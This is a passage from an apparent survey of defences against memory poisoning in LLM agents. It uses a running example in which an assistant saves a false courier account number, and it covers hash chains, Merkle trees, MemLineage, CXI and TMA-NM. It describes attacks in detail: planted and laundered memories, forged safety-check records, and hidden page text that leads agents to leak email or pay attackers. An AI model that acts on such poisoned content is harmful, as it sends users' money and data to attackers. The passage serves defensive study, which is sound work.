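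Leong then tested 29 hosted models without any defence, and 18 of them leaked the email at least once. GPT-5.4 had no leaks in 40 runs, but it sent no email in those runs because the user had asked only for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 added the attacker as a recipient in all 20 runs.

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked the message in 11 of the 17 runs where they had saved a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the 23 where they had saved a warning, a reminder to verify the rule, or nothing about the address. Leong didn't control the wording of the memories, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that memories are safer when they preserve doubts about their source.

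### Comparing memories with one another

A different approach is to let the agent store and recall freely, and to look for memories that don't fit with the rest. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, point out that a harmful memory can look sensible by itself. "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice until a phishing email arrives. Their defence therefore examines what each memory would lead the agent to do:

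1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the current request, four by default.
2. The model reasons about the request once for each memory, using only that memory.
3. The software reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of things and the relations between them.
4. It scores how far each chain departs from the others, and drops the memories whose scores exceed a threshold.
5. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate store. If the agent's next plan resembles one, the agent has to reconsider.

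The lessons address mistakes that build up over time. An agent that stores its own decisions as examples can repeat a mistake, store the repeated mistake as another example, and become more confident in it.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure fits their retrieval results on an agent that handles medical records, where poisoned memories got through 100% of the time without the defence and about 2% or less with it. The share of attacks that changed the agent's final result fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. When the attacker planted memories through ordinary conversation, the success rate fell from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini. The defence also lowered that model's accuracy on harmless medical tasks, from 83% to 71% with one search method and by less than two points with the other.

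Attacks succeeded less often when more memories were compared. On the medical agent with a small Llama model, the success rate was 42% with two memories and 4% with eight. But each extra memory needs its own round of reasoning. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that A-MemGuard took about 380 seconds and used about 75,000 tokens for ten requests, roughly twice the time their own defence took.

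Liu and colleagues also reran A-MemGuard on newer models, with mixed results. On GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 12% with one set of medical records but only to 65% with another. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 80% to 62% for an agent that answers general questions. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully, but the variation is too large to dismiss.

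A-MemGuard relies on most memories being sound, so it failed to protect the medical agent in which Karamchandani and colleagues had planted a majority of forged memories. Having a language model make the comparison did not help. A-MemGuard lowered the attack's success rate only from 52% to 46% on their question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on their shopping agent, and these differences could be due to chance.

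Nora's store may hold only one note about how to pay Harrow Parcels, and its notes about other couriers can't confirm or contradict the account number. A check that rejected the note for being unusual would also reject many genuine new facts. *MemLineage* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking where each memory came from, and the paper suggests that A-MemGuard could serve as an additional check.

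Even a store without a single false record can mislead an agent. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, had agents form a general policy from a history of past experiences, and manipulated that process in five ways. They counted how often the resulting memory made an agent choose wrongly on questions it had answered correctly both without memory and with a clean one. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a version of A-MemGuard adapted to the test:

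| Manipulation | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Write the harmful policy straight into memory | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Add fabricated experiences | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Use true experiences that suggest too broad a policy | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| Keep only a misleading selection of true experiences | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| Change the order in which the agent learns from true experiences | 56.8% | 21.4% |
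| Average | 58.8% | 50.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the attacks on order. The misleading selection is perhaps the hardest case for any check on individual memories, because every record the agent keeps is true. When Pan and colleagues let the agent learn from the full set of experiences, it answered 96% of those questions correctly, compared with 29% when it learned only from the misleading selection.

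## What does a signature on stored context prove?

Unlike comparing memories with one another, cryptography can show whether someone changed a record after the agent stored it, and it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. But a valid signature on Nora's courier note would show only that someone with the assistant's private key signed exactly those bytes. It wouldn't show that the account number is right, that the note is the latest one on the subject, or that no other notes have disappeared. Other cryptographic tools can help with the last two problems.

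### What to sign and where to check it

Besides the note's text and sources, the signature should cover anything else that later decisions depend on, such as the date. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed memory entry, which for the courier note might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Content hash | The hash of the note's text |
| Signer | The memory service |
| Origin | Nora's request, the agent's step and the tool call that fetched the page |
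| Retrieval policy | Whether later sessions may recall the note |
| Expiry | The date after which the store deletes it |

If a security team later discovers that the March session was compromised, it can use the origin field to find and quarantine every entry from that session.

Ordinary code has to check a stored entry before it reaches the context, because an attacker might persuade a model to accept a bad one. In the design in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), every legitimate memory carries an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. Software outside the model drops any record whose HMAC is missing or wrong. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, because both need the same key, so signatures are better when outsiders have to do the checking. The paper also warns that authenticating memories leaves other routes open. For example, an attacker can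 put a false claim in a fake tool result, which never passes through the memory check.

*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) proposes also checking signatures on incoming text against a list of trusted public keys. This could help Nora if Harrow signed its payment details and her assistant already had Harrow's key, because a stranger who edited the comparison page couldn't produce Harrow's signature. But this is only a design, and it depends on companies signing what they publish.

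### Hash chains

Signatures on separate entries don't reveal that an intruder has removed one or changed their order. A hash chain does, because each new hash includes the previous one:

- H₁ = HASH(entry 1)
- H₂ = HASH(H₁ ‖ entry 2)
- H₃ = HASH(H₂ ‖ entry 3)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits entry 2, H₂ changes and so does every hash after it. Software can detect this by recomputing the chain and comparing the last hash with a trusted copy. The copy needs protection too, since an intruder who can replace it can hide an edit by recomputing the rest of the chain. A system can sign the last hash, store it elsewhere or use HMACs throughout.

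Checking a whole chain takes longer as the chain grows. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured about 1.5 milliseconds for a chain of 1,000 entries and 150 milliseconds for 100,000. Software can avoid most of this work by recording how far it has already checked.

### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward when someone wants to check a single entry, because the proof involves all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. This last hash is the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

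```
                  root
              /          \
         h1-4              h5-8
        /    \            /    \
     h12      h34      h56      h78
     / \      / \      / \      / \
    h1  h2   h3  h4   h5  h6   h7  h8
```

Suppose the courier note is entry 3 and Nora's accountant has a signed copy of the root. To prove that the note belongs to the log, the assistant's software sends the accountant the note and three sibling hashes: h4, h12 and h5-8. The accountant's software then does the following:

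1. It hashes the note to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1-4.
4. It combines h1-4 with h5-8 and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, the note is in the log, and the accountant hasn't had to see the other seven entries. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A log of a million entries needs 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. According to the manual for the logging software Quipu-Log, that proof is 640 bytes.

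In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify trees of this kind for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. They add one prefix before hashing an entry and another before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a hash from inside the tree as an entry. They also define a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown. If the accountant saved the root, h1-4, when the log had four entries, the software now needs to send only h5-8, because combining the two hashes gives the new root.

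Neither proof shows that the assistant has retrieved everything relevant. If entry 7 corrects the account number in entry 3 but the search returns only entry 3, the proof for entry 3 is still valid.

### Replay, rollback and deletion

In a replay attack, someone reuses a genuine signed item where it no longer applies. If Nora signs an approval to pay Harrow £40, an intruder could copy the approval and submit it again the next month. The signed text therefore needs to identify the payment and include a number that the system accepts only once.

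A rollback restores the whole store to an earlier state. Suppose Harrow changes banks and Nora's assistant records the new account. An intruder then replaces the store with last month's backup, which still has the old one. Every signature and hash in the backup is valid. A counter inside the store doesn't help, because the rollback restores its old value too. To detect the rollback, the system needs an outside anchor, which is a recent root or counter kept where the intruder can't change it. The restored log lacks the later entries, so it can't supply a consistency proof from the anchored root. Entries added since the last anchor are still vulnerable, so a system that anchors once a day can lose up to a day of records unnoticed.

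If only one person can see an anchor, the log's operator could also give Nora one root and her accountant another, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible, so they treat the log as a trusted third party. Nora and her accountant could detect this by comparing roots.

Deletion is harder, because people sometimes have good reasons to remove a memory. In *MemLineage*, the software adds a signed deletion marker and leaves the original log record in place, so nobody can secretly remove an entry. Because the log holds only a hash of each entry's identifier and signature, the store could in principle erase the text of a private note without breaking the log.

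### Signing prompts and chaining context

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) combines several of these tools in a system that also limits what an agent may do. The paper assumes an attacker who controls the documents and databases the agent reads, can influence the agent's conversation history, and knows its tools and rules. It also assumes the attacker can't break the cryptography, tamper with the registry of agents, or compromise the company that runs the model.

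The user's request becomes a signed prompt with a policy attached. When the agent derives a smaller task from it, the new prompt carries the text and signature of both its immediate parent and the original request. Its policy combines the parent's with those of the tool and the organisation:

- The agent may use a resource only if all three policies allow it.
- The agent may not use a resource if any of them forbids it.

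A derived prompt can therefore never have more permissions than its parent, which Rajagopalan and Rao state as a theorem. If Nora's request in March forbids payments, white text on the comparison page can't cause one, however many smaller tasks the agent derives. Code checks the signature and the combined policy before each tool runs.

The agent's context belongs to one user or agent, and each tool call adds to its hash chain:

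- H(n+1) = SHA256(H(n) ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here σ is the signature on the request for the tool call, and SHA256 is a standard hash function. Each request also includes the context's current sequence number, so an old request fails the check. The context can also store signed confirmations that later steps can require, for example that someone has removed the names from customer data.

Rajagopalan and Rao list 24 attacks in six categories and report that the system detected all of them with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They don't give the models, the number of runs or the harmless tasks behind these figures, so the results are closer to a demonstration than a measurement. To detect one category, in which an attacker gradually shifts the task, the system relies on language models to compare each step with the original request. Rajagopalan and Rao list this protection as cryptographic, but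 the cryptography protects only the text of the request, not the models' comparison.

They say that their system doesn't verify intent or stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. In April, Nora's request has to permit a payment. The hash chain would also preserve the false account number, because the number really was part of a tool's result.

### Moving memories between systems

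*Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) deals with a different situation, in which a user moves an agent's memories from one company's model to another's. During the transfer, someone could alter the memories, or the new agent could receive more than it should. The new agent could also treat text in an old memory as an instruction. Ravindran's file format covers past events, facts, skills, current goals, and the agent's identity and preferences.

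Each entry's identifier is the hash of its content, including the identifiers of the entries it came from. The fact "Harrow's account ends in 4471" would thus point to the record of the visit to the comparison page. The receiving system makes three checks:

1. It recomputes every entry's hash and compares it with the identifier.
2. It confirms that every source entry exists and that no entry is its own ancestor.
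3. It computes a hash of the whole collection and checks the operator's signature on it.

It then removes entries that the new agent has no permission to read, marks the rest as data and neutralises known injection phrases.

In tests, the software detected all 1,000 changes to individual fields and all 500 changes to the links between entries. Any correct use of hashes should achieve this, so the result mainly shows that the code works. The software also blocked all 200 injection attempts, but these followed known patterns, and attackers can reword their text. Nora's note contains no injection phrase. The hashes would match even if the assistant had left the comparison page out of the note's list of sources, because they only detect changes made after the list was written. None of the three checks looks for a newer version of the file, so an old export would pass.

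Ravindran also ran a pilot with 50 tasks and three pairs of older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. The score was the new agent's success rate divided by the original agent's. It averaged between 0.84 and 0.88 with transferred memories, and 0.35 without them. This suggests the format preserves useful information, although Ravindran describes the results as preliminary. Checking the hashes of 127 entries took 4.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

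### When the signer is the problem

Rahman and Kim measured what signatures achieve when the attacker controls something that is allowed to sign. They used forged records of safety checks, like those of Karamchandani and colleagues. A compromised but authorised plugin writes the forgeries, so they carry valid signatures. These are the results for GPT-4o with reworded forgeries:

| Defence | Attack success | Legitimate skips preserved |
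|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, which looks for suspicious wording | 99% | 67% |
| Signatures on memory entries | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeat the safety check | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 100% |

The last column covers cases in which the agent really had done the check and could safely skip it. Signatures made no practical difference on any of the three models tested. The verification worked correctly each time, but it checked who wrote the entry, and the attacker was an authorised writer.

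Rahman and Kim's own defence keeps a separate ledger of safety checks that only the code performing the checks can write to. When the agent tries to skip a check because a memory suggests it is complete, the software looks for a matching ledger entry about the same subject. The ledger is an HMAC chain, so an attacker can't add an entry without the key. The cryptography supports a stronger conclusion here because the code that writes the entry also performs the check.

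The ledger protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it. A check never expires unless the developer adds an expiry date. The entries record that a check took place but not its result, so the developer would have to make sure that a failed check can't justify skipping the next one.

The same principle applies to the courier note. Nora's browser tool can sign a record that a certain page displayed "4471" on a certain day, but it cannot determine whose account that is.

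### Tying permission to one exact action

A system can tolerate false memories by controlling what they can authorise. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes one such system, CXI. It assumes that an attacker can write web pages, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents. It trusts the user's request, the policy, the tools and the computer running the checks.

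Suppose Nora's assistant proposes a payment to Harrow. CXI handles it roughly as follows:

1. The software writes an action manifest, a precise description of the call. It includes the tool, the recipient, the account number, the amount, the version of the policy and a one-time number. A hash of the manifest identifies this exact call.
2. Code checks every field that matters. It rejects a value from untrusted text unless other trusted code has approved that value for that field. For the account number, this code might require a match with a supplier list that Nora maintains.
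3. If the call includes content that a tool will interpret, such as a change to a program, code works out its exact effect and checks that the effect is authorised.
4. The software looks for a single-use permission to make this call. It marks the permission as used before it runs the tool.

Let m be the manifest. The rule is then:

- Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

The call may go ahead only if its fields, its effects and the decision to make it are all authorised for the same manifest. If anything changes the account number after approval, the hash changes and the permission no longer matches. A replay fails because the permission has already been used. The false number from the comparison page would fail at step 2 if the memory store had kept its origin or the software treated unlabelled memories as untrusted.

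Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 tasks in which agents changed code. No unauthorised call went through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The other 169 failed for different reasons:

| Reason | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The software couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed change had no authorisation | 61 |
| The change went ahead but didn't solve the task | 35 |

Another test covered 720 runs on AgentDojo, with 199 safe completions. The runs span six conditions, so these totals don't give a completion rate for CXI. In the conditions with the full set of checks, CXI authorised 204 actions, and Santos-Grueiro found no violations. A separate test of the single-use permissions included 29 attempts to use them in ten faulty situations, such as repeated requests, and none led to a duplicate action.

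These checks were needed because four open-weight models, given a choice between an authorised value and an attacker's value, chose the attacker's in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt explaining the policy reduced this to 67. Santos-Grueiro also compared CXI with simplified versions of other approaches on 20 attacks. CXI stopped all 20, tracking the source of each argument stopped 12, and single-use permissions without checks on the fields stopped 8. Because the other approaches were only approximated, the comparison is better evidence of the value of combining the checks than of how any rival system performs.

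The lack of violations shows that the software enforced its policy, but someone has to write that policy correctly. Writing it for 24 tools meant classifying 149 fields, and an audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. If the code that approves account numbers accepted any number in the right format, CXI would let Nora's assistant pay the attacker, and the payment would not count as a violation in the tests.

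The tests also don't cover the whole design. In the design's strictest form, the model generates each important field in a separate call that contains no untrusted text, but the tests on practical serving software checked narrower versions of this separation. For commercial models such as GPT-5.5, the researcher could control what went into each call but not what happened inside the provider's system.

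### Blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A public blockchain is useful when a log's operator might rewrite it. The operator publishes each new root on the blockchain and can't later replace it unnoticed, because many independent computers keep copies. Wright (2025), in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, proposes recording every step of an agent's reasoning in Merkle trees with roots on a blockchain. Wright presents a formal design rather than experimental results, and concludes that such agents "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history". A ledger can support only the claim about history, because it permanently stores whatever the agent records, including errors such as a false account number.

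Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about data, such as that a log contains a certain approval, without revealing the data. Wright includes them to protect privacy. Nora's accountant could confirm that she approved a payment without reading the rest of the entry, but would not learn whether she was right to approve it.

Secure hardware helps when an intruder may control the computer. A protected chip can hold the signing key so that nobody can copy it, and some chips can certify which software is running. CXI has no such protection, and Santos-Grueiro notes that a compromised computer could falsify its evidence. *MemLineage* describes hardware protection for keys as an extension outside its main tests. Even if the key is perfectly protected, the chip will sign whatever the agent's software submits, including the agent's own summary of a poisoned page. In *MemLineage*'s tests,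 a version that relied on signatures alone accepted such a summary because the agent had written it.

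## Can a trust label survive when the model rewrites what it read?

When Nora's assistant saved the false account number, it wrote the note in its own words. A signature would confirm that the assistant wrote the note, even though a stranger chose the number. Security researchers call this laundering, which means rewriting or relaying untrusted content so that it appears to come from a trusted source. A taint label on the web page helps only if the software copies it to the note, and the software can't see which parts of the context shaped what the model wrote.

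Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to launder a memory:

- In a self-summary, the assistant paraphrases the page into a note of its own. The note contains no suspicious wording and lists the assistant as its author.
- In an echo, a trusted tool repeats the attacker's content. For example, the assistant enters the false number in Nora's accounting program, which later returns it as Harrow's payment details.
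- In manufactured agreement, the attacker plants the same number on several pages, so that independent sources seem to confirm it.

### How often the source disappears

Zhan, Guo and colleagues measured how often models lose track of where a claim came from when they write memories (*When Memory Becomes Authority*, 2026). They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, such as where the user lives, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came only from a tool, a document or the assistant. Seven models then turned the histories into memories, using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from products such as Mem0 and Letta.

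In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories implied more authority than their source had. In the other, the model saved none of the claims that the user hadn't made. On average, the models saved 26% of such claims, and about two thirds of those they saved had lost the qualification that mattered. For example, "A web page gives Harrow's account as 4471" became, in effect, "Harrow's account is 4471".

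Much of the apparent safety therefore came from the models dropping claims. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the claims gained authority they shouldn't have had. Adding an instruction to preserve who made the claim and any uncertainty reduced this to 9.9%. That is a big improvement, but the remaining failures occurred even though nobody was attacking the system.

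A low attack success rate can hide how often a model's memories misstate the source of what it read. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write memories from AgentDojo tasks. Only 8.3% of the attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the memories presented outside text as the user's own history or an established routine. Many more attacks could have succeeded with a different request or a more obedient model.

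### MemLineage's family tree

One remedy is to record each memory's ancestors. *MemLineage*, which appeared in May 2026, describes a system with six modules:

1. The metadata module records who wrote an entry, its trust level, and the earlier entries that may have influenced it, called its parents.
2. The signature module signs all of this, so nobody can change the label unnoticed.
3. The log module adds each entry to a Merkle log.
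4. The graph module works out an entry's trust level from those of its parents.
5. The retrieval module checks the signature and the log, drops entries that fail, and marks the rest with their trust levels.
6. The action gate checks those marks before a sensitive tool call.

The graph module tracks trust through rewriting, which signatures can't do. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, so a higher number means less trusted. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the entry. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything that was in the context. Another uses a second model to score each parent's influence.

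A link counts only if its weight exceeds a threshold τ. The entry then takes the least safe level among the parents that count:

- t(c) = max { t(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Suppose the courier note has two parents, the comparison page (level 3, weight 0.9) and Nora's request (level 0, weight 0.6). Both weights are above the threshold of 0.1, so both parents count, and the note gets level 3.

*MemLineage* includes a theorem called Untrusted-Path Persistence. If a chain of entries starts at level 2 or 3, and every link has a weight above τ, then the last entry is also at level 2 or 3. The proof goes link by link. The unsafe parent counts at each link, so the child's level can't be lower than the parent's. The theorem holds across any number of sessions, but it doesn't show that the weights are right.

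### A label that fades

The weights matter most when an agent summarises its own summaries. The assistant might turn the courier note into a supplier list, the list into a monthly digest, and so on. A model that scores influence may see less of the original page each time. *MemLineage* illustrates this with weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step:

- w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

| Step K | Weight of the link |
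|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.216 |

The label survives all five steps only if the threshold is below about 0.216. A higher threshold weakens the protection because the software ignores more links.

For chains of five steps, *MemLineage* recommends a threshold of at most 0.10 in its introduction but below 0.10 in its detailed discussion. The second version seems to be a mistake, because a threshold of exactly 0.10 preserved the label for five steps. For three steps, the paper recommends at most 0.30, although any threshold below 0.441 satisfies the formula. Both recommendations are lower than the formula requires because the experiment included no thresholds between 0.10 and 0.30 or between 0.30 and 0.50.

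The extra caution is still useful because the 30% decay is assumed rather than measured in any model. If the weights halved at each step, the fifth weight would be about 0.056, and the label would be lost even with a threshold of 0.10.

### When in doubt, trusted

If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the entry trusted. This is the most permissive choice possible for the action gate, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of limitations. Earlier, the paper calls the choice conservative because the software doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence. An attacker can get an entry labeled trusted without forging a label by making its link to the page look weak.

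*MemLineage* demonstrates three ways in which this goes wrong:

- The agent saves a note without recording the page as a parent.
- The page's link has a weight of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3, so only the trusted parents count.
- A chain of summaries becomes so long that its last link falls below the threshold.

The sensitive action went ahead each time. The model that scores the links also reads the attacker's text, which could contain an instruction to give every parent a low score. MemLineage passes the text to that model as quoted data and limits its length, which makes such an attack harder but not impossible. The software also assigns a low weight when it can't reach the scoring model. Under the default rule, a weight below the threshold removes the label, although the paper describes this fallback as safe.

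Stricter settings closed all three gaps in the tests. One setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parents, but it also blocked a harmless case in which the user had directly stored an instruction to send an email. Nora would have to confirm such instructions again or link them to a trusted source.

### What MemLineage's tests cover

The main tests ran on a scripted harness, in which a program that always responds the same way replaces the agent. MemLineage stopped all three types of attack, including one that used a laundered summary, while signatures alone stopped only the attack whose entries had no valid signature. These results confirm that the code follows its rules, but they don't measure how often a real model would lose the link between a page and a note.

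A small test did use real models across two sessions. GPT-5.3-codex summarised an outside document in the first session and recalled the summary in the second. It sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence, and never with MemLineage. With so few trials, the MemLineage result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

The researchers also tested the action gate on six pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking environment. One of the six attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, and all six succeeded when the researchers made the agent trust records in tool results. With MemLineage, none succeeded in either setting. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these pairs test the gate rather than the family tree.

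Besides refusing, the gate can ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the model try again, or replace only the attacker's value with one from a trusted source. If the comparison page gives one account number for Harrow and a trusted bill gives another, the gate can put the bill's number into the payment. With such repairs, the agent completed five of the six banking tasks in the ordinary setting and four in the deliberately vulnerable one, compared with two in each without a defence. However, the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real assistant would need a bank or a supplier to provide them.

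### TMA-NM fixes the origin when the agent writes

Louck, who introduced TMA-NM in June 2026, argues that the decision in MemLineage comes too late, because by the time the agent acts, an attacker may have weakened the evidence about where a memory came from. TMA-NM therefore fixes each memory's authority when the agent saves it, according to the channel through which the content arrived. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support a sensitive action, the agent's own notes can only inform its answers, and external content has no authority.

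The software labels anything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted. A note based on an untrusted page keeps that label however the assistant words it. If the assistant passes the false number to the accounting program, the program's answer is labeled untrusted too. The software doesn't need to track what happens inside the program, because it records what went in.

When Nora's assistant proposes a payment, the software takes these steps:

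1. It picks out the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. If no untrusted memory proposed that value, the payment goes ahead.
3. Otherwise, it looks for trusted sources that confirm the number. Two are enough if they are independent, which means that they have separate identities, different organisations run them, and they don't draw on the same data.
4. If it can't find two, it asks Nora to approve the payment. Her approval covers this tool, this account and this amount, and it works once.
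5. Without her approval, it refuses.

Three web pages with the same number don't count in step 3, because none of them is a trusted source. A bank's record and Nora's own supplier register might count as two trusted sources.

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority by transforming it. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to memory x, and let f be any combination of the three kinds of laundering. A non-malleable defence satisfies:

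- D(f(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and f

This adapts the restriction on endorsement that Cecchetti and colleagues proposed for programs. Louck checked it on a small formal model of an agent with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirmations. A program called a model checker explored all 3,270 states the agent could reach and found none in which untrusted memory caused a sensitive action without confirmation or approval. When Louck removed the rule that fixes the origin, the checker found a successful attack. It also found an attack on defences that rely on a memory's wording or on links that an attacker can break. In that attack, the agent stores the text, paraphrases it and then acts on the paraphrase.

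Such a check is exhaustive only for a model of that size. Louck also verified by machine that no single step can break the safety property, but part of the argument extending this to any number of memories and sessions was done by hand.

### The contest between the two

Louck then compared five defences on eight language models. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
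|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the memory's content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control within a session, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

All five systems completed every legitimate action that had enough trusted confirmation. TMA-NM's zeros come from 192 runs for each kind of attack, so they aren't due to a small sample. The figures for the rival systems call for more caution, because Louck reimplemented those systems instead of running the originals.

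The session-based defence has the same rates as no defence because Louck assumed that it treats everything in memory as trusted. That assumption is fair if the memory store drops the labels at the end of a session, but it guarantees the result. The result therefore isn't evidence about a version of FIDES whose store keeps the labels.

The lineage result depends on how often a summary loses its link to the source. In a follow-up on three models, laundering text through the model's own summary succeeded 78% of the time against the lineage defence, because Louck's version lost the link and then treated the note as trusted by default. MemLineage's simplest method gives full weight to everything in the context, so it would keep the link as long as the software recorded the page as a parent of the note. The 78% is therefore an estimate of how often laundering succeeds once the link is lost, and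 the rate at which summaries lose the link would have to be measured separately.

Changing the default from trusted to untrusted stopped every self-summary attack in the follow-up, but 74% of the echo attacks still succeeded because the value had come from a trusted tool. The change also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. A lineage system could stop echoes by recording what the agent passes to each tool. Louck accepts this but regards such a system as a version of TMA-NM.

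That concession makes the dispute smaller than the table suggests. TMA-NM also needs a record of ancestors, because the software can't pass distrust on to a note without a record of what went into it. The remaining differences are that TMA-NM doesn't let a model's estimate remove a link, and that it gives untrusted information a way to become usable.

In another comparison, Louck's lineage defence made no difference to the Trojan Hippo attack, which succeeded 78% of the time with or without it. Louck explains that the attacker's address didn't conflict with any entry in a trusted register. But MemLineage's gate refuses sensitive actions that depend on external ancestors, rather than checking for such conflicts, so this comparison provides little evidence about MemLineage itself.

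Louck also removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time. Without the rule that fixes the origin, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the confirmation route, no attack succeeded, but utility fell from 96% to 77% because the agent could no longer act on genuine outside information. Removing the decision log changed neither attack success nor utility, since the log is for later audits.

The 96% depends on trusted sources being available to confirm information. When legitimate information had no such source, TMA-NM never acted on it automatically. Nora might find two independent sources for a national courier, but probably not for a local bookbinder. Louck hasn't measured how often two such sources exist in practice.

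### What the guarantee takes for granted

TMA-NM's guarantee assumes that the software labels every origin correctly. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of missing and forged labels on a similar system of their own, PPMF, in which a summary may not have more authority than its least trusted source. When a fifth of the labels were missing, PPMF still blocked every attack, but it completed only 81% of legitimate actions because it treats anything unlabelled as untrusted. PPMF has no way to recognise a forged label, and when 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

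Requiring two confirmations limits the damage from a single compromised source. When Louck let the attacker control one trusted source, no attack succeeded. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third confirmation brought the rate back to zero.

The software also has to track every input. A model could assemble an account number from digits scattered across several memories, and Louck acknowledges that TMA-NM may not recognise the result as untrusted. Some of Louck's tests matched values by their text, and an attacker could evade that matching by disguising the values.

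Even a user's own words can mislead if some are missing. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that fixing the origin of each message doesn't prevent a user's messages from being replayed, reordered or omitted. If Nora writes "pay Harrow" and then "wait until Friday", and a summary of the session keeps only the first message, the remaining instruction is hers, but an agent following it could pay Harrow earlier than she wants. The paper's gate requires the complete sequence of the user's messages in the original order.

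These labels share a limit with CaMeL's tags. As *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains, a memory from a trusted source can still be false. If Nora copies the false number from the page and types it in herself, every system described here will treat it as coming from her.

### When everything is tainted

The safest way to track inputs is to assume, as FIDES does, that everything in the context influenced the output. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, take this approach for agents that run continuously. In their design, the inputs to an action include every web page, memory and tool result the model has seen since the session began. If the software can't list them all, it blocks the action. They prove that no sensitive action with an untrusted input can go ahead without the owner's approval, as long as everything that enters the agent's context or memory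 passes through the software's checks.

Taint spreads from session to session, as it did under the sending block. Once Nora's assistant has opened one comparison page, even its note of what she said counts as untrusted. After a few weeks, almost every memory would carry the label, so it would no longer help to tell them apart.

Zhan and colleagues tested giving every memory the least trusted label of any source in the conversation. Unauthorised actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 49.4% to 5.1%. Five of the seven models completed no legitimate tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, which often ignored the labels, completed most of the legitimate tasks that were still done. When each memory had its own accurate label, unauthorised actions fell to 5.8% and the models completed 53.9% of the legitimate tasks.

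*MemLineage* reports a similar contrast for 13 actions in which trusted and untrusted information appeared together. A rule that judged the whole context allowed none, while a rule that checked the source of each detail, such as the recipient or the amount, let nine be completed and still blocked every value from the attacker. Under the second rule, the account number for a payment to Harrow has to come from a trusted source, but it doesn't matter if the assistant has also read a stranger's opinion of the drivers.

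Merging memories also spreads taint. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions, with a memory that merged entries on the same topic every five sessions. In one version, a merged entry took the lowest trust level of its parts, and untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. A planted note about a supplier's account could therefore lower the trust level of what the user had said about it, causing both to expire. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the memory lacked the necessary detail for 12% of requests. This fell to 2% in a version that enforced the labels and never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones.

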